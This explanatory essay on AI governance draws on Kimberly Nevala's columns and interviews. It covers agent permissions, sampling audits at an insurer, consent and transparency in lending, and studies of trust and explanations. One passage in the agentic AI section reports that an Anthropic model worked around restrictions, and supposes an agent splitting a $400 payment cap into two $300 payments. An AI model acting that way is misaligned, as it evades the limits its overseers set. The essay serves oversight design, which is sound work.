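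Katz once favored monitoring everything in real time but now thinks the volume makes that very hard. Katz recommends finding the riskiest users, applications and workflows first, limiting some agents to reading data, and requiring a human supervisor for critical actions. Companies also need a plan for when something goes wrong. One large client detected an attempt to bypass its AI system's safeguards and then asked Katz what to do. Tenable sells security software, so Katz has an interest in companies worrying about this, but the advice on permissions costs little to follow.

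The insurer could have staff recheck a random tenth of the 720 completed claims. That sample of 72 would contain one or two mistakes on average, but nearly a quarter of the time it would contain none. If the agent's error rate doubled to 4%, there would still be a more than 40% chance of finding at most two mistakes. A single clean sample is therefore weak evidence, and the insurer would do better to combine several months of results or check more claims. It should also watch the escalation rate, because a fall from 10% to 4% might mean that the agent has improved or that it has started missing doubtful claims.

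The insurer should pause the system if these figures change too much. Ryan Carrier, who heads ForHumanity, a nonprofit that writes criteria for AI audits, points out that no law specifies how far a model may drift before it no longer serves the purpose the customer agreed to. In Pondering AI's *Auditing AI with Ryan Carrier*, from March 2025, Carrier calls the choice of threshold an ethical decision that data scientists are not trained to make, and assigns it to an ethics committee. The insurer should choose the threshold before launch, so that pressure to excuse poor results doesn't influence the choice.

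Carrier also wants independent auditors to examine the whole life of a system, from design to decommissioning. By deployment it may be too late to fix the data. Developers often get a more accurate model by removing unusual data points, and Carrier notes that those points often represent people, including people with disabilities. At the insurer, the 14 mistakes might fall mainly on customers whose circumstances the developers had treated as noise. The auditor should compare error rates between groups of customers, because an overall rate would not show this.

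Independence means that whoever helped build the controls cannot also audit them. Carrier compares doing both to grading your own homework, and cites Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that both advised and audited Enron, as a warning. The principle is sound, but Carrier does not compare audited and unaudited AI systems, and ForHumanity stands to gain influence if audits become common. A small insurer may only be able to afford to use a competent employee from another department.

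### Is agentic AI just workflow automation?

The November 2025 column opens with the claim that agentic AI is best understood as complex workflow automation in which people must deliberately design, or better, constrain, every step. This is both a description of how the systems work and a recommendation for how to build them, and the two need to be assessed separately.

The description fits the systems Vogel builds, in which ordinary software looks up the customer, the model reads the letter, and more software decides what happens next. It was already incomplete as an account of agents in general, and by late 2026 it was plainly too narrow. Agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, choosing many of the steps as they went. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, with minimal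 real-world impact, in which its model Claude took actions that nobody had intended or designed into a workflow, including working around restrictions.

The recommendation is more convincing. Limits matter more when an agent can choose its own steps, but a company can no longer rely on listing the permitted ones. It has to restrict what the agent can access and do. A payment system that rejects anything over $400 is a stronger limit than an instruction not to pay more, but the insurer still needs to test whether the agent can get around it by making two payments of $300.

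Nevala's correction of "designed" to "constrained" allows this reading. But constraining every step gives up much of what a capable agent can do. The insurer loses little on routine claims, because it wants the same answer every time. When investigating a suspected fraud ring, it might do better to let an agent choose its own steps on a read-only copy of the records and have a person decide what to do about the findings.

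### Whether people can keep up

All of this relies on people to set limits, take difficult cases and check results. Dataversity's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, an opinion article about data governance, argues that such arrangements fail as they grow because exceptions increase faster than staff can resolve them, queues delay decisions, and teams bypass the controls to finish on time. The article proposes that systems enforce the rules while people design policy and deal with exceptions. It relies on experience and gives no figures, but the mechanism is plausible. If the insurer's volume rises tenfold and nothing else changes, people will have 2,800 claims to handle and the agent will complete about 144 wrongly.

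The best reply in Nevala's work is that she does not ask people to review everything. In the November 2025 column, people decide in advance which claims the agent may handle and when it must stop, and there are both automated and human checks for problems. Dataversity recommends something similar. This approach follows from her view that governance guides people's decisions, since one decision about scope can cover thousands of claims.

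That answers the objection to reviewing each claim but doesn't solve the problem of a growing number of exceptions. The insurer could make the length of the queue one of the agent's limits, so that the agent takes on no new kinds of claim while staff are behind. It could also use a second AI system to check the first. Nevala was wary of that idea in the conversation with Katz, where she linked it to the way risks compound when several agents interact. Some automated checking is hard to avoid at high volumes, but two systems built on the same model may misread the same form in the same way.

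Human review can also get worse while the number of reviewers stays the same. Holmström expects people to become less engaged as they get used to an agent's output, and to lose expertise while remaining formally accountable. Nevala raised a related problem with Vogel. Staff used to learn complicated claims by starting with simple ones, which the agent now handles. Vogel had no solution. An insurer could have trainees decide some simple claims without seeing the agent's answers, then compare the two. This would be slower than letting the agent handle them all, but the trainees would learn the work and the insurer would get an independent check on the agent.

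## Telling users and affected people what a system does

When a lender buys a model that recommends whether to approve loans, the loan officers who use it can ask for training, question a recommendation or complain to the vendor. The applicants it assesses may not know that the lender has a model. Officers need to know when to disregard the model, while applicants need to know how to challenge the result.

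### Consent and fair exchange

The lender first owes the applicant an explanation when it collects the data. In the 2019 article for DBTA, Nevala points out that a company asking for consent often doesn't know yet what it will use AI for, so it asks for consent to everything. That may protect the company legally, but it does not earn trust. She proposes asking instead whether the person who consented would reasonably expect this use, and whether both sides think the exchange is fair. She believes people share data very willingly when they see a clear benefit to themselves or to society.

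Suppose the applicant uploads three months of bank statements to prove their income. Using the statements to check income passes both tests. If the lender later searches them for pharmacy purchases to guess whether the applicant's health might affect repayment, that search fails the first test and probably the second, since the applicant gets nothing in return.

What customers expect can differ from what they think is fair. Few expect a lender to compare their statements with those of known fraudsters, but many might think it fair once they heard about it. If every lender searched for pharmacy purchases, customers could reasonably expect it, but it would be no fairer. Asking whether customers would think a practice fair is therefore the better safeguard, but the lender can't answer that without asking them.

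### Closing information imbalances

An information imbalance is the gap between what a system's makers or operators know about it and what its users and the people it affects know. In *Addressing Information Imbalances* (DBTA, September 2022), Nevala calls this gap profound and says that leading AI researchers consider it an ethical issue in its own right. One reason is that public misunderstanding can allow companies to deploy invasive or unsound systems, even unintentionally.

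Nevala argues that every governance tool exists to close a gap between what one group knows and what another knows. Executives use policies to set out what they expect of employees. Standards pass on what experienced developers have learned, and data stewards share one department's knowledge with the others. A company that doesn't know which gap a policy should close is wasting its time or giving staff a reason to ignore the program.

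Nevala wants the company to state the motive, method and intended use of each policy, role or data product. The motive covers the problem it addresses, the people it matters to and the result the company expects. The method covers how the company produced it, what data it used and where errors are likely. The intended use covers how much weight people should give an output, much as complexion does in the decision profile.

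We can therefore test any governance document by asking who learns what from it. But most of the column is about gaps inside a company, and telling a loan officer how a model works does not help the applicant understand it. The applicant also lacks power, and even one who understood the model perfectly would still need a way to make the lender reconsider.

### Transparency as small print

In *Is Transparency the New T&C?*, a June 2023 column for DBTA, Nevala compares much of what companies call transparency to terms and conditions, where the important part comes after pages of scrolling text, when most people have stopped reading. She says transparency done well ensures that a company has vetted a system for its intended uses and identified predictable misuses. It also involves explaining why the safeguards are there and telling the people subject to the system about its benefits and failings.

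Poor disclosure shifts risk to people who can't be expected to check the company's claims. Nevala's example is the large language model. A developer publishes a model card, a document describing a model's uses and limits, that lists all the ways the model is unreliable, and tells users in the small print to verify every output. But the publicity exaggerates what the model understands, and other companies build it into products sold as sources of knowledge. If a user then relies on a false answer, the developer can say it gave a warning.

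The design can also undo the warning, because first-person replies, bashful apologies and emoticons play on people's tendency to trust whatever sounds human. Susie Alegre, an international human rights lawyer, said of companion chatbots in Pondering AI's *Righting AI with Susie Alegre* (January 2025) that even people who know they are talking to an AI can quickly start to respond as if it were a person. Nevala added that presenting such products as humanlike was becoming a way for companies to avoid liability for them.

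Nevala's description of these models as "reliably unreliable" is dated, because models have improved a great deal since 2023. Verification is still a problem, though, because a user who sees an error once a month has less reason to check than one who sees an error every day.

Evidence on short warnings is mixed. *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail* (Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu, 2026) reports a randomized controlled trial in medical education in which such warnings failed. But *PaperTrail* (2026) notes in a review of earlier research that simple disclaimers can be effective if they stay on the screen. Nevala does not want companies to drop warnings, but she argues that disclosure is not enough without honest design and restraint in what a company releases.

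### Trust, trustworthiness and explanation

In a March 2026 interview on the SAS blog, Nevala distinguished trust from trustworthiness. Trust is the belief that something will perform as expected, and trustworthiness is the extent to which it will. Her example was a nephew who swears he has brushed his teeth. She trusts that his toothbrush will touch toothpaste, "but not necessarily his teeth", so she supervises him.

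That month's column, DBTA's *Governing Perception*, looks for the same gap at four levels of governance:

- **Business:** Do customers, employees and shareholders think the company acts as it says it wants to? The lender may consider itself careful while applicants consider it arbitrary.
- **Analytics:** Do people understand how much an AI output can tell them? A loan officer may read a 70% chance of repayment as a promise.
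- **Data:** Does the data represent the problem and the people it is supposed to represent? Bank statements may say little about somebody who is paid in cash.
- **Operations:** Is the system delivering the results the company expected, and do its users agree? Faster decisions are less of a success if good customers are leaving.

Nevala says a mistaken view of what a system is affects how people build it as well as how they use it. Someone who believes a language model is an independent agent is unlikely to spend money on safeguards, and may see them as getting in the model's way.

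In the interview with SAS, Nevala said the biggest misconception about explainability is that a model must be correct or fit for purpose if its output can be explained. She had argued in 2019 that this judgment remains with people, so she would use explanations to inform decisions and design, but never to justify them.

### A rejected loan application

Suppose the lender refuses anyone whose monthly debt payments would exceed 40% of their income. The applicant would owe $900 a month. The model estimates their monthly income at $2,000, which makes the share 45%, and recommends a refusal. But the applicant also earns $500 a month from a weekend job, which the model mistook for gifts because the employer pays through an app. With the correct income of $2,500, the share is 36% and the applicant qualifies.

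The lender could disclose its use of AI in either of these ways. The first three rows follow Nevala's motive, method and intended use.

| What the applicant needs to know | Disclosure that only protects the lender | Disclosure the applicant could act on |
|---|---|---|
| Motive | We use advanced technology to improve our service. | We use a model to estimate whether applicants can afford their payments. |
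| Method | We may draw on information from a range of sources. | The model read your last three bank statements and found income of $2,000 a month and payments of $900. It sometimes misses wages that arrive through an app. |
| Intended use | Automated outputs may contain errors. | The model recommends a decision. A loan officer makes it. |
| How to challenge the result | By applying, you accept automated processing. | Send us any payslips we missed within 30 days. An officer who can reverse the decision will look at them. |

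Every sentence in the middle column may be true, but none would help the applicant discover the missing $500. The right-hand column illustrates Nevala's point that an explanation can be accurate even when the decision is wrong, but it also lets the applicant see the mistake and correct it. The fourth row is closer to the rights to object and to obtain a human review, which she discussed in 2019, and is not part of her 2022 template. Without that row, the applicant would understand the mistake but have no way to challenge it.

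The reason for a decision can also be bad even when the data is correct. If the lender refused the applicant for changing phone numbers twice in a year, the explanation might be accurate, and frequent changes might even predict missed payments. Somebody at the lender would still have to decide whether that is an acceptable reason to refuse a loan.

A lender has a fair reason to keep quiet about what triggers a fraud check, because disclosing it could help fraudsters. But telling applicants what income the model assigned to them reveals little that a fraudster could use.

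The applicant's options also depend on the law. Alegre recommends looking at AI through the Universal Declaration of Human Rights because it covers much more than bias, including privacy, education and health. The declaration is hard to enforce in court, but it has led to laws that people can use. In the UK, for example, the Human Rights Act binds public bodies, and people can ask a court to review those bodies' decisions. That would help someone challenging an immigration decision more directly than it would help a private lender's customer, though Alegre notes that the state may also have to pass laws protecting people from companies.

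How useful such rights are depends on people's access to justice, which varies with where they live and sometimes with who they are. Nevala doubted that individual lawsuits would be enough to stop harmful uses of AI. Alegre agreed, but thought lawsuits could alert legislators to the dangers. If a lender explained its refusals and corrected its mistakes, many applicants would not need a lawyer.

### How far trust exceeds trustworthiness

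SAS has tried to measure the gap Nevala describes. For SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2025), the market research firm IDC surveyed 2,375 IT professionals and business leaders across North America, Latin America, Europe, the Middle East and Africa, and Asia Pacific. It found that 78% of organizations claimed complete trust in AI, but only 40% showed advanced or higher levels of trustworthiness. About 46% had a mismatch between the two.

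In the January edition for governments of SAS's *Data and AI Impact Report* (2026), about 35% of organizations had high trust in AI but low trustworthiness, so they risked relying on it too much. Another 11% had low trust but high trustworthiness, and risked using good systems too little. The remaining organizations were either low on both measures (45% of the total) or high on both (only 9%). Among banks, 34% risked overreliance and 13% risked underuse.

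Only 44% of organizations fall in the high-trust half of this breakdown, but in the headline figure 78% claimed complete trust, so the two must use different thresholds or measures. According to *Study*, SAS's press release for the survey, 48% of respondents reported complete trust in generative AI, 33% in agentic AI and 18% in traditional AI. The 78% may count everyone who completely trusts at least one kind.

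The other half of the comparison has a bigger problem, because Nevala's definition of trustworthiness concerns how a system performs, while SAS's index measures how much organizations say they have invested in practices such as data governance, explainability and risk management. IDC did not test their systems. A bank with a poor model and a large ethics department could therefore score higher than one with a simple, accurate model and little paperwork.

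SAS commissioned the research and has a commercial interest in the result. The report also includes praise for SAS's products from a business partner. This doesn't make the numbers wrong, and the finding that people trust generative AI more than older, more explainable kinds fits Nevala's argument about humanlike design. But the survey shows only a gap between confidence and reported effort, not how many organizations trust systems that don't work. It also didn't include the people organizations use AI on.

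### Whether explanations help people rely on AI appropriately

Appropriate reliance means following a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues developed a way to measure it in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (2023). In her July 2025 DBTA column, *Appropriate Reliance*, Nevala describes it as a user's ability to judge whether an output is accurate or applicable. She blames overreliance partly on misunderstandings of how AI works and partly on deliberately misleading design and marketing.

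Most of the column applies the idea to people. Employees with too little authority work around the rules or play down problems, while those with too much may choose quick fixes that harm the company later. Nevala suggests asking staff which decisions they should and should not make, and checking whether the cases they escalate share a cause that better guidance could remove. At the lender, officers who send every self-employed applicant to a manager may only need a rule for calculating irregular income.

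Recent experiments give limited support to the idea that explaining each output improves how people rely on AI. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time. Explanations raised the rate at which people followed correct advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. They did not help people catch bad advice, which participants rejected 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. With explanations, people made better decisions overall, but mainly because they agreed more often with an AI that was usually right.

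People may also catch more AI errors when an explanation argues both for and against an answer, rather than only for it. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, gave high school graduates science and mathematics problems too hard for most of them, with AI answers that were wrong half the time. In the study, people who saw only the answer rejected about 46% of the wrong ones. Those who also saw an argument for the answer rejected about 42%, and those who saw arguments on both sides rejected about 53%. Each group had only 25 people, so these differences are uncertain.

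Explanations can also help more in some tasks than in others. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that explanations made people more confident about visual puzzles but no more accurate. On logic questions from the US law school admission test, explanations raised accuracy from 48.5% to 72.5%. They also raised the share of the AI's mistakes that people corrected from 27.5% to 47.5%, though that still left more than half uncorrected. Explanations probably helped more on the logic questions because readers can check a verbal argument against the question.

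Giving users evidence they can check seems more promising. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found that citations to the underlying analysis made correct claims seem more accurate, and incorrect claims less accurate, than no explanation did. But a wrong explanation can be worse than none. In *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, a trial with 111 medical students, Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026) found that misleading explanations reduced diagnostic accuracy, while correct ones did not significantly improve it.

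The lender would therefore do better to show its loan officers the payments that the model counted as income, and the case against its recommendation, than to give them a fluent paragraph supporting it. That would help the officers question the model. These experiments tested people who could reject the AI's advice. The rejected applicant can't do that, but may be the only person who knows about the weekend job, and so needs to see the figures and to reach someone who is required to consider an objection.

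### Managing perception or managing opinion

Nevala writes in the March 2026 column that "to govern is to manage perception". That could also describe public relations. If the problem is a gap between what a company is and what people think of it, the company can close the gap by advertising.

Nevala says that governance is not about PR or ethics-washing, although companies have used it that way. She cares about perception because it changes behavior. A user who thinks an output must be true, for example, does not check it. The aim is for people to trust a system as much as it deserves, and her examples of ways to achieve this include measuring data quality and deliberately adding friction to a user's work.

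This is a good answer because it means that governance must sometimes lower trust, but the column gives outsiders no way to tell whether a company is correcting a perception or exploiting it. In a study by Mishra and colleagues, people rejected 25.0% of an AI's wrong advice when they saw that its separate assessments of a car's photographs and specifications agreed, compared with 37.5% when those assessments were hidden. The AI was no more accurate when its assessments agreed. A company could therefore add such a display in the name of transparency and make its users less careful.

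Readers can check whether the company has ever done anything that made people trust its system less. The lender could, for example, publish how often officers overturn the model's refusals, or require an officer to open the bank statements before confirming a refusal. The bank statement check would slow officers down and would be unlikely to appeal to the marketing department.
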